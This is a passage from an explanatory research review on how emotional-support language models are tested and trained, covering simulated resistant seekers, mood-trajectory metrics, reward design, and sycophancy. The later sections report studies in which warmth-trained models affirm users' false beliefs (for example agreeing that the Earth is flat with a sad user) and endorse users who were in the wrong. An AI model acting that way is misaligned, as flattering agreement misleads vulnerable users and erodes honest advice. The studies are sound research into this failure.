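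Both supporters acknowledge his frustration in nearly every reply, but only GPT-5.4 changes the kind of help it offers. Two conversations are too few to show how often either system behaves this way, though the scores for adaptive strategies (3.02 and 1.30) are consistent with the difference. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* found similar repetition in other systems. Supporters apologized repeatedly to resistant seekers and kept asking questions in the same way when seekers said little.

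GPT-5.4's conversation also contains an odd reversal. Once the man has wording for both women, he says it is specific enough and he will try it. GPT-5.4 wishes him well and tells him not to expect to solve everything at once. In his next message, he says GPT-5.4 is good with words but his mother will accuse him of siding against her, and by the end he has given up. People do have second thoughts, but a forced deterioration would look the same.

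### General and specialised models

Large general models did better than the specialised ones with both kinds of seeker. Yang and colleagues suggest that support skills partly emerge from general language ability, and that specialised models have adapted too closely to the cooperative seekers in their training data.

The specialised models are mostly small and the leading general ones very large, so this comparison can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size. Comparing SoulChat2.0, which has 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions, with the similarly small Qwen3-8B is more informative. SoulChat2.0 scored higher on all ten of EmoHarbor's scales with cooperative seekers, but it lost this lead with difficult ones, and the two models scored nearly the same on most scales. This is consistent with its training having prepared it for cooperative people, though the scores with difficult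 seekers were so close to the minimum that there was little room for the models to differ.

Qin and colleagues explain the general models' lead less favourably. Their simulated client resists when a counsellor's approach seems to confirm the client's negative beliefs, and otherwise cooperates. A model judge gave general models the highest scores in this test too. But these models relied heavily on explaining psychology and asking for information, which Qin and colleagues regard as a way of avoiding resistance without dealing with it. A counsellor may equally provoke little resistance by being good at the job. The study's expert ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the experts rated two specialised models and four versions of the team's own system, but no plain general model. The version they liked best used GPT-5.4 to write its replies.

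Other human ratings show a smaller gap or none. Liu and colleagues report that counsellors who rated conversations with ResistClient gave SoulChat2.0 2.14 out of 3 for handling resistance and GPT-5.1 2.04. In Yang and colleagues' study, the counsellors gave Doubao an average of 3.27 across the ten scales, only slightly more than EmoLLM's 3.10.

Even the ranking of the specialised models is uncertain. With Yang and colleagues' cooperative seekers, SoulChat2.0 averaged 4.03 and MindChat 2.20. In EmoHarbor, which uses essentially the same ten scales, SoulChat2.0 averaged 1.73 and MindChat 3.02. The two tests used different profiles, seeker models and judges, and perhaps different versions of the systems. Because such differences can reverse the ranking, it is a poor basis for choosing a counselling model.

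### Training on difficult conversations

Yang and colleagues also used their simulator to produce training data. They generated 1,000 cooperative and 1,000 difficult conversations with GPT-5.4 and fine-tuned a small general model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on one set, the other, or a mixture. These are its scores with difficult seekers:

| Training data | Empathy | Adaptive strategies | Engagement | Mood improvement |
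|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Cooperative conversations | 2.60 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Difficult conversations | 2.76 | 2.50 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Mixture | 2.80 | 2.62 | 1.68 | 1.42 |

Learning from GPT-5.4 produced most of the improvement, even when the conversations were easy. Difficult conversations helped more than easy ones with adapting to the seeker, but not with mood. The mixture's lead may be partly due to having twice as much data, if it contained all 2,000 conversations.

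After training on the mixture, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than Claude 4.6 Sonnet for empathy, adaptive strategies and mood improvement with difficult seekers. It may have learned a good deal about handling resistance, but it had also practised with the simulator that later tested it and learned to write like the model that this judge rated highest. Testing it with ResistClient or with people would show how much of the gain carries over. The results are still evidence against blaming specialisation itself, because the fine-tuned model outscored all seven existing specialised systems by a wide margin.

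### How much of the low mood the simulator causes

The simulator forces a deterioration in 30% of updates, which makes improvement hard for any supporter. Suppose that each forced deterioration moves the seeker one step down the emotional ladder and each successful reply moves them one step up. To leave the seeker better off on average, the supporter has to succeed in more than 43% (0.3/0.7) of the other updates, the only ones in which it can raise the seeker's mood. Real steps vary in size, but the chance of getting through ten updates without a forced deterioration is only 3% (0.7¹⁰).

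A supporter can receive the lowest score for mood improvement because of a deterioration that was decided at random. When deterioration occurs, the controller must attribute it to the supporter's latest reply, for instance because the reply misunderstood or ignored the seeker. The judge sees the resulting description of the seeker's emotions and uses a scale on which the lowest score, 1, is for supporters who cause or worsen negative feelings.

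Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each control separately, with SoulChat2.0 as the supporter:

| Seeker | Engagement | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.66 | 3.24 |
| Reveals little | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| Terse or vague | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Takes little part | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Resists support | 2.38 | 1.90 |
| Emotionally volatile | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| All of these | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Volatility alone produced 96% of the total fall in mood improvement. Resistance alone also cut the score, from 3.24 to 1.90, so SoulChat2.0 has trouble with people who reject its help. But the score of 1.02 is weak evidence of how well it would do with seekers whose feelings depend on what it writes.

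The counsellors' ratings suggest that the simulator is harsher than the people it imitates. Even though they were deliberately playing difficult clients, the counsellors gave the eight systems an average of 2.4 for mood improvement, compared with 1.03 with the simulated seekers. However, the counsellors may have been generous, and only three of them tried each system.

Random changes of mood may also make a seeker less believable. *Beyond Compliance* compared client simulators, one of which assigned the client a random emotion at each turn. Counsellors rated its realism at 1.95 out of 3, well below ResistClient, which derives a reason for resisting from the client's history and the counsellor's last message. Yang and colleagues' controller also supplies a reason, but in a forced deterioration it does so after the outcome has been chosen at random.

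Scores also depend on which model plays the seeker. When GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 in that role, SoulChat2.0's engagement score rose from 1.12 to 1.96, higher than GPT-5.4's score with the original seeker. Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the scores themselves because every system faced the same seeker model and the same odds of deterioration.

The study didn't test people as supporters, so nobody knows what a good counsellor would have scored. GPT-5.4's 1.52 for mood improvement would be a serious failure if counsellors averaged 4, but close to the best anyone could do if they averaged 1.6. *HEART* compared models with people on angry and sceptical seekers, but only on single replies, so it can't show how counsellors would score over a whole conversation.

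All of these results also depend on one judge. Across the eight systems that the counsellors tried, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.71 for human-likeness, 0.28 for empathy and 0.09 for mood improvement. Yang and colleagues point out that the judge gave every system about the same very low score for mood, which leaves little variation to correlate. With only eight systems, even the higher correlations are uncertain. The best reason to think that difficult seekers do expose weaknesses comes from *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*. It used a simulator with no forced deterioration, and human experts saw an even larger drop than the judge did on most skills.

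### Fitting support to the person

Showing the judge what the seeker feels is more defensible when those feelings are a response to the conversation. EmoHarbor does this too, and Ye and colleagues checked it against people's ratings of the 183 real conversations mentioned earlier. They gave model judges the conversation alone, the conversation and the person's profile, or the conversation, the profile and simulated thoughts for each turn.

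The extra information brought the judges closer to the people's own ratings. For Qwen3-235B, the correlation with people's ratings of how well the replies suited them was 0.28 with the conversation alone, 0.32 with the profile and 0.44 with the simulated thoughts. For mood improvement, it rose from 0.43 to 0.54 and then 0.61. For safety, it hardly changed, presumably because a judge can recognise an offensive reply without knowing much about the person. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how well people felt the replies suited them, so the simulated thoughts are a rough guess at what a person felt.

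EmoHarbor's seekers have varied personalities but aren't deliberately difficult. Even so, many models scored lower for appropriateness, meaning how well their responses suited the individual seeker, than for empathy. GPT-4o scored 2.79 for appropriateness and 3.70 for empathy, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.88 and 2.63. A model with this pattern might reassure a seeker who wants concrete advice. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored higher for appropriateness than for empathy, so the results don't support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models consistently fail to tailor their support for every model tested. GPT-5's lowest scores were for mood improvement (3.31) and engagement (3.40), so its replies apparently suited the seekers better than they cheered or interested them.

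Qwen3-235B, which was also the judge, had the highest average score, 4.13. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its extensive training in Chinese, the language of the main test. Its judging may also have been biased towards its own style, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.01 lower.

EmoHarbor also counts a conversation as a failure when the seeker ends it before the limit of 15 exchanges. Ye and colleagues say that most early endings happened because the support wasn't working, and models with higher scores did keep seekers talking longer. But the phrases that end a conversation include "That's all" as well as "I don't want to continue", and a person may leave early because they have what they came for. If the man with the quarrelling family had left to talk to his mother when he first said he would, EmoHarbor would have counted that as a failure.

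## A simulated user's mood and the supporter's goal over a long conversation

A score given at the end of a conversation doesn't show how the seeker's mood changed along the way. Two people can finish equally calm, one after steady improvement and the other after repeated relapses. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, AAAI 2026) therefore estimates a simulated seeker's mood after every turn. Other researchers have studied whether the supporter model pursues a goal over several turns, and how to train it to do so better.

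### Bad news in the middle of a conversation

Tan and colleagues wrote 328 situations covering 14 kinds of trouble, such as burnout, family conflict and money worries. They also wrote 1,152 events that could make things worse. For example, someone who regrets past choices might have to hear about more successful peers at a family gathering.

In the experiment, GPT-4o played the seeker for 40 turns in each of 118 situations, and the supporter was one of 18 models. During each conversation, GPT-4o was told about zero, one or three upsetting events. The supporter wasn't told about them and had to infer from the seeker's next message that something had happened.

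The extended version of the paper, *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025), includes a conversation with an employee whose colleague spreads rumours and takes credit for other people's work. At turn 31 the employee sees a photo of the whole team having tea without them. As supporter, Mistral's model suggests stretching or drinking water, while GPT-4o suggests that the employee create their own space, for instance by decorating their desk. Both are small steps, but GPT-4o's suggestion responds to the employee being left out.

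The prompt usually told the supporter which approach to take, such as changing the situation, shifting attention or reinterpreting what happened. In one condition the supporter had to choose and adapt the approach itself. In English, the seeker's mood stayed lower in this condition than on average for 15 of the 18 models. This fits the evidence that models have trouble choosing a strategy, although the situations also varied between conditions.

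### Average level, "volatility" and centroid

A separate language model reads each seeker message and rates the mood from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). If s₀ is the mood at the start and s₁ to s_T are the moods after each of T turns, the *baseline emotional level* is the average:

BEL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

*Emotional trajectory volatility* is harder to interpret. Volatility usually means the size of the swings in either direction, but here rises count as positive and falls as negative:

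ETV = (1/T) Σₜ (1 − sₜ₋₁)(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

The first bracket gives more weight to changes that start from a low mood, because Tan and colleagues consider it harder and more valuable to help someone who feels very bad. A seeker whose mood only worsens has a negative score.

Suppose mood has three levels: low (0), neutral (0.5) and good (1). Two seekers start at low and end at good, but the second relapses along the way.

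| Seeker | Moods | BEL | Terms of the ETV sum | ETV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 | 0.19 |
| Relapse | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25 | 0.25 |

The seeker who relapsed gets the higher ETV, although a measure of stable improvement should score that seeker lower. The fall from neutral to low subtracts 0.25, but the climb back adds 0.50. This happens because the researchers changed the weighting when they simplified their formula. Their original definition compares the probability of moving up between two levels with the probability of moving back down, and it weights both directions by the lower level, so a fall and an equal recovery cancel out. The simplified version weights each change by the level where it starts, so a fall lowers the score by less than an equal recovery raises it.

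Rearranging the simplified formula shows how much this matters:

T × ETV = (s_T − s₀) − ½(s_T² − s₀²) + ½ Σₜ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)²

The first two terms depend only on the seeker's mood at the start and end, while the last grows with every swing, up or down. Over 40 turns, a mood that alternates by 0.1 adds as much to the sum as a slow, lasting rise from 0 to about 0.23. ETV therefore rises with upward movement, as intended, but also with ordinary volatility.

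The third measure, the *emotional centroid position*, has two coordinates: the average mood before each change and the average mood after it. The second coordinate equals BEL. Subtracting the first from the second gives (s_T − s₀)/T, the net gain per turn, which is 0.25 for both seekers in the example. Tan and colleagues read this difference as a sign of consistency, but steady progress and a relapse can produce the same value.

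### Which models kept the mood up

The table shows eight of the 18 models, with English scores before Chinese ones. On the published scale, a BEL of 50 is halfway between negative and positive.

| Supporter | BEL | ETV |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 49.0 / 45.1 | 22.9 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48.9 / 43.8 | 22.0 / 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.6 / 45.3 | 20.4 / 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 / 38.9 | 21.2 / 12.7 |
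| o3 | 44.0 / 39.2 | 20.2 / 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.4 / 34.7 | 19.9 / 10.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character | 34.9 / 37.5 | 17.7 / 14.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 33.9 / 27.9 | 15.9 / 7.0 |

Open and closed models did about equally well, and the two models built for role-play did no better than the general ones. Even the best supporters left the seeker's average mood slightly below the midpoint. The mood returned to neutral fairly quickly when there were no upsetting events, and took longer when there were three.

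Every model had a higher ETV in English than in Chinese, and all but Doubao's role-play model had a higher BEL. Tan and colleagues conclude that models give better long-term support in English. They may be right, but the mood reader matched human labels on 90% of English test dialogues and only 75% of Chinese ones. GPT-4o may also play a gloomier seeker in Chinese. Either could produce a gap in scores even if the support were equally good in both languages.

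The recovery itself is uncertain because of how the mood reader is designed. Before judging each message, it receives several guesses about the seeker's previous mood, drawn at random from a distribution. The researchers assume that effective support improves mood, so they move the centre of this distribution from negative towards neutral as the conversation goes on. In later messages, the guesses therefore suggest that the seeker was already feeling better. The same shift applies to every model, so it affects the height of the mood curves more than the models' ranking.

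A better mood can also be the wrong goal. Shifting attention away from the problem raised mood fastest in both languages. Marta might well feel better for an hour if the supporter got her talking about a holiday, but her husband would still think she was at work. *EIBench* (2026), which also scores models by changes in a simulated user's state, found that models were better at support and building rapport than at keeping boundaries when the user pushed back.

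### Sending each reply as a tool call

A supporter with a goal, such as finding out what stops Marta from telling her husband, has to keep it in mind while responding to her. Developers already train models to do something similar with tools. The model runs a search or code, reads the result and decides what to do next, until the task is done. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability carries over to conversation.

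They compared three set-ups. In the simplest, the model writes each reply from a prompt and the conversation so far. In the second, it reasons privately before each reply, but the next request omits that reasoning. In the third, which they call *tool-mediated interaction*, the model sends its reply by calling a tool named "interact", and the seeker's answer comes back as the tool's result. The model's earlier reasoning stays in its context, and the whole conversation is presented to the model as one long task with many steps.

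*ESC-Eval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests emotional support using 2,801 descriptions of distressed people, compiled from seven datasets, and a seeker model trained to play them. Raters found the seeker's conversations hard to tell from the human originals. Zhao and colleagues collected 59,654 human ratings of 14 supporter models and used them to train ESC-RANK, an automatic judge. In the human ratings, general models such as GPT-4 did well on advice and skill but badly on sounding human, and models trained for counselling scored higher overall.

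Chen and colleagues used 331 of the descriptions, with five supporter turns per conversation. The prompt contained a list of the eight support strategies and instructions to write two to four sentences and ask clarifying questions only when helpful. The table shows ESC-RANK's overall preference score, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| How the supporter replies | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
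| Directly | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| After reasoning | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| After reasoning, with earlier reasoning kept | 1.61 | – |
| Through tool calls | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The third row is a control for the effect of keeping the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue in *EmoTrace* that models can't sustain support because they keep the words of a conversation but discard the thinking behind earlier replies. If that were the main problem, keeping the reasoning should have helped. With Qwen it lowered the score slightly, so the gain from tool calls must have come from something else about the format.

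Chen and colleagues read 18 conversations from each main set-up to see what had changed, covering a job search, a family conflict and a breakup. With tool calls, the supporter asked for a specific new detail and got it in 13 of the 18 conversations, compared with two each for direct replies and reasoning alone. In seven of those 13, its next reply used the detail to give concrete help, which happened once with direct replies and never with reasoning alone. In one conversation, the supporter learned that a job-seeker had no experience in graphic design and suggested building a portfolio. When the job-seeker found the idea of freelance work daunting, it narrowed the advice to a small personal project.

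The premature reply to Marta lacks this sequence. But the researchers chose these three cases because tool calls had helped most in them, so the counts exaggerate the typical difference. Across all 331 cases, the change was modest. Supporters with tool calls reflected feelings 8.1 percentage points less often in turns three to five and made suggestions 5.4 points more often in the last turn.

ESC-RANK was trained on ratings of much older models, and its average scores for empathy and fluency were 3.00 in every set-up, so it no longer separates systems on those qualities. The tool-call replies scored slightly lower for sounding human. Nobody measured whether the seekers felt better, and five turns gave the supporter little time to lose sight of the goal.

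Even so, the experiment did not change the models' weights or main instructions. The models seldom asked a question and then built on the answer in ordinary chat, but they did so more often when the conversation looked like a task. This suggests they can hold a goal across turns better than chat usually shows. The task format also helped in price negotiation, where the goal is a price and no judge rates empathy. Qwen's average margin as a buyer rose from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 means it got its target price.

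### Which turn deserves the credit

Training could teach a supporter to pursue its goal consistently, but only if it rewards replies that make later progress possible. In Marta's better conversation, the supporter's opening question brings no relief, but all the later progress depends on it. The question would earn no reward if each reply were scored on its immediate effect.

Real conversations show the same difficulty. In ESConv, Gong and colleagues found that the seeker's next message showed less distress after 48% of suggestions but only 30% of questions. Timing explains part of the difference, because questions come early, when people are still describing their trouble. A model trained only to lower distress in the next message would learn to make more suggestions and ask fewer questions.

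Scoring the whole conversation has the opposite fault. If it ends well, every reply gets the same credit, including the clumsy ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, combine the two kinds of reward. They use EMPA, in which a judge tracks how far the seeker is from having three needs met: being understood, being comforted, and getting help to move forward. The remaining needs are coordinates x, y and z, and the distance left to cover is

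φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for a reply is the distance it removes, rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ. Its *return* also counts later progress, with each further turn counting for 5% less:

Rₜ = rₜ + 0.95 rₜ₊₁ + 0.95² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here are two invented conversations that start at a distance of 10. One supporter opens with a question, the other with reassurance.

| Reply | Question first: distance left | Reward | Return | Reassurance first: distance left | Reward | Return |
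|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5.42 | 8 | 2 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 5.70 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.95 | 8 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 7 | 1 | 1.00 |

Judged by immediate reward, reassurance is the better opening, by 2 to 0. Judged by return, the question is better, by 5.42 to 2.86.

MICA's training runs four conversations from the same starting point. Comparing several replies to exactly the same conversation would be ideal, but conversations diverge after the first reply, and branching at every turn would soon produce too many to run. MICA therefore compares each return with the others at the same turn, and each immediate reward with those from all turns in the four conversations. It weights the two comparisons equally.

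The table shows EMPA scores before training and after three kinds of it.

| Model | Before | One reward per conversation | Each turn's own progress | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Rewarding each turn for its own progress worked better than giving the whole conversation a single reward, even though per-turn rewards ignore how a reply affects later turns. MICA scored 4.6 to 7.9 points higher than the per-turn baseline. Some of that gain may come from how MICA scales the rewards, since the baseline compared replies across seekers who varied widely in how hard they were to help.

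Zhang and colleagues also trained with three different judges, and the average EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points. They kept the same simulated seeker throughout. Dependence on the seeker is more worrying, because Huang and colleagues found that changing the seeker model altered a planner's strategies far more than changing the critic did. It is somewhat reassuring that the training used Qwen3-235B as the seeker, whereas EMPA was designed around Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both models play characters from the same benchmark, and gains on two tests without a simulated seeker were only a few points.

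The benchmarks also give different results for the same models. Before training, Qwen3-32B scores more than 55 points higher than Qwen3-8B on EMPA, but in Tan and colleagues' English test, their average mood levels are 46.9 and 46.6. EMPA's judge scores whether a reply met a need, while the mood reader measures positive feeling in the seeker's words. Apparently a supporter can elicit positive feeling without doing much to meet the seeker's needs.

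### The course of real and synthetic conversations

All of these methods assume that a simulated seeker's mood responds to the supporter roughly as a person's would. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, by Gong and colleagues, gives reason to doubt this. They used a language model to label the emotion in every message across ten datasets, to compare ESConv with partly real and fully synthetic counselling conversations.

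In ESConv, 95% of conversations begin with negative feeling and 67% end with positive feeling. The first clear sign of recovery comes a little past the middle of the conversation on average, and about half of the net relief comes in the last fifth. Seekers also relapse after that first sign, and only about half of their later messages are positive.

Synthetic seekers can reach similar endings in different ways, largely depending on the instructions used to generate each dataset. In SimPsyDial, where separate models play client and counsellor, 84% of conversations end positively. In one set that Gong and colleagues generated, 57% of the seekers never changed between negative, neutral and positive. PsychEval's prompts call for setbacks and resistance, and its seekers change more often than real ones.

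What the synthetic conversations lack, besides brief turns, is a close connection between what the supporter does and how the seeker feels next. Gong and colleagues measured this with *conditional mutual information*:

I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

Here X is the supporter's strategy or emotion, and Y is the seeker's distress (low, medium or high). The value measures, in bits, how much X helps predict the next level of distress when the current level is already known. Two speakers can seem to respond to each other when both are just following the usual stages of a conversation. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled supporter turns from the same fifth of the conversation, recalculated the value, and subtracted the result from the original value.

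They then tried to close the gaps with more detailed prompts, using GPT-4o to write both sides of 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a new one for each targeted property.

| Measure | ESConv | Original prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end positively | 67.3% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Start of recovery (0 = beginning, 1 = end) | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Turns using the two commonest strategies | 34.6% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
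| Information from the supporter's strategy (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Information from the supporter's emotion (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Change in distress per supporter turn | −0.041 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

The prompt could change when the seeker recovered but barely affected how the seeker responded from turn to turn. Three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better on turn-to-turn responses. None closed as much as 15% of the gap on either information measure or on relief per turn.

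ESConv is an imperfect standard. It was the only fully real dataset in the comparison, and its creators selected conversations that went well, which probably strengthens the link between support and relief. Even so, the link is weak. It measures 0.039 bits out of a possible 1.58 for three levels of distress, so knowing a real supporter's strategy barely helps predict the distress in the next message.

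The link weakened especially in SimPsyDial and in Gong and colleagues' own two-model conversations, which matters for mood scores because these benchmarks use the same arrangement. If the seeker tends to recover on a schedule, a rising mood curve is weak evidence that the replies caused the rise, and even weaker evidence that a particular turn did. Differences between supporters can still be meaningful, since all of them face the same schedule, and Tan and colleagues found a 15-point spread in average mood. EMPA avoids part of the problem because its judge scores the reply, but its scores then depend on the judge's idea of what the seeker needed.

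The choice of seeker model also matters. Among the conversations that Gong and colleagues generated in a single pass, those by GPT-4o showed about twice as much relief from beginning to end as those by other models. GPT-4o also played every seeker in Tan and colleagues' test. One way to check the mood curves from that test would be to answer the seeker with replies copied from unrelated conversations. If its mood still rose back to neutral, the recovery would be coming from GPT-4o, not the supporter.

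## Warmth and agreement with the seeker

People in distress sometimes blame themselves unfairly, misread others or behave badly, so helping them can mean disagreeing. Agreeing with them can still lift their mood quickly, which would register as success on a mood score. *Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. The counsellors who played difficult clients complained of sycophancy when systems sided too readily with the seeker in a conflict.

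For example, telling Marta "Of course you're scared to tell him" validates her fear and is ordinary good support. A similar reply, "You're right to keep it from him for now", endorses her decision even though the supporter knows almost nothing about her marriage, and it could keep her sitting in the car park.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that making a model warmer also makes it agree more with users' false beliefs. The warmer models also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no belief.

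### Five models trained to sound warmer

The researchers fine-tuned five 2024 models to sound warmer: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. For training data, they took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations on many subjects and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. The rewritten replies expressed empathy, validated the user, said "we" and used informal language. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models came across as warmer.

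The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares the original and warmth-trained versions of each model on questions with known answers. Both versions answered 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract mentions 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase on any of the four tasks. In one example, most models say it is a hoax that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

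Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. Warmth training apparently left most of the models' knowledge intact but made their answers in conversation less reliable.

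One possible weakness is that GPT-4o may have softened some facts while rewriting the replies to be warmer, in which case the models would have learned inaccuracy directly from the examples. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the rest could contain altered facts. The cold control makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a rewrite meant to be blunt would tend to soften facts less than one meant to be warm.

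### Sadness, false beliefs and a prompt for warmth

In further tests, the researchers added to each question a sentence that expressed an emotion, mentioned the user's relationship with the model, or gave a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contains | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
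| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single addition, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and tells them they're right. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

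Sycophancy explains only part of the increase. In the comparison that gave 12.1 points for a false belief with an emotion, the gap was still 6.8 points when the message contained neither, so more than half of the warm models' extra errors came without a stated belief to agree with. Shorter replies explain little of the increase, since adjusting for length lowered the average only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

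Most prompts for emotional support ask for warmth, so it matters whether prompting for warmth does the same damage as training for it. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt. The effects were similar to those of training, but smaller and less consistent. The largest drops in accuracy were in cases involving false beliefs, at 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

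The experiment shows that adding warmth in these ways made these models less accurate. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, whose developers can train for warmth and accuracy together. People may also rarely express sadness and ask a factual question in the same message. But the training conversations were mostly unemotional, and a companion app trained on intimate ones might do worse. The researchers also found early signs that warm models affirm users too often when giving personal advice, where there is usually no reference answer to check against.

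### Personal advice and the other person's side

When there is no answer key, researchers can compare models with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The researchers also tested the models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their part in a conflict. They chose only posts in which the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the user in 51% of them.

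These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a clear position, so the 48-point gap applies to fewer than a third of those replies.

The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. One version of the model endorsed their actions and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about half a point higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

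The study had no neutral version of the model, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people feel guilty. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, and someone who had done nothing wrong would have little reason to apologise. Still, a model given only one side of the conflict changed how people judged themselves.

In another experiment, the team varied tone and content separately. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. So disagreement can still have its effect when it is expressed warmly. The risk Ibrahim and colleagues found is that training a model to sound warm also changes what it tells people.

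Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *ELEPHANT*. (Five of its six authors worked on the study above, and the sixth is Ibrahim.) They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. In one conflict, a mother tells her daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid", and the daughter later refuses to help her. GPT-4o told both the mother and the daughter that they were not in the wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Flash sided with the daughter in both versions.

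On average, the 11 models cleared both sides in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 68% for the smallest Llama model. This test doesn't depend on Reddit having picked the right side, because a model with consistent standards should rarely clear both. But GPT-4o may have made some wrongdoers more sympathetic when it retold their stories, which would make clearing both sides more reasonable.

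### How ratings can favour comfort

Developers commonly train assistants on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. If raters choose comfort over correction, a model can learn to comfort people instead of correcting them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of their results. Another is that people soften hard truths for friends, so a model trained on human writing learns warmth and evasion together.

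Their experiment didn't test either explanation. The warmth training used examples to imitate, without ratings. It may have brought out a tendency the models had learned earlier, but the experiment can't show where it came from.

In the live chats, people rated the agreeable model higher. *ELEPHANT* also examined datasets that developers use for preference training. On requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In a second dataset, the figures were 5% and 4%. These differences are much smaller than the gap between models and people on advice requests, where models validated the user in 72% of replies and people in 22%.

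A small preference can have a large effect, however, because training amplifies it. Suppose that whether one reply in a pair validates has nothing to do with whether the other does. With rates of 38% and 33%, raters would then choose the validating reply about 55% of the time when only one of the two validates, which is odds of 1.24 to 1. In the standard theory of preference training, if nothing else about the replies affected the reward, the result would be

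new odds of validating = old odds × 1.24^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point, as in direct preference optimization. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about ninefold, and a model that began at the human rate of 22% would end at about 72%. The match with the real models is luck, since β = 0.2 would give about 46%. The calculation shows only that a slight preference among raters could be enough.

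Preference training can also make a model validate users less, depending on which replies are preferred. ELEPHANT trained the smallest Llama model on pairs of replies in which the preferred one validated the user only when people had done so. On new requests for advice, the model's validation rate fell from 59 percentage points above the human rate to 12 points below it.

### When validation is the right reply

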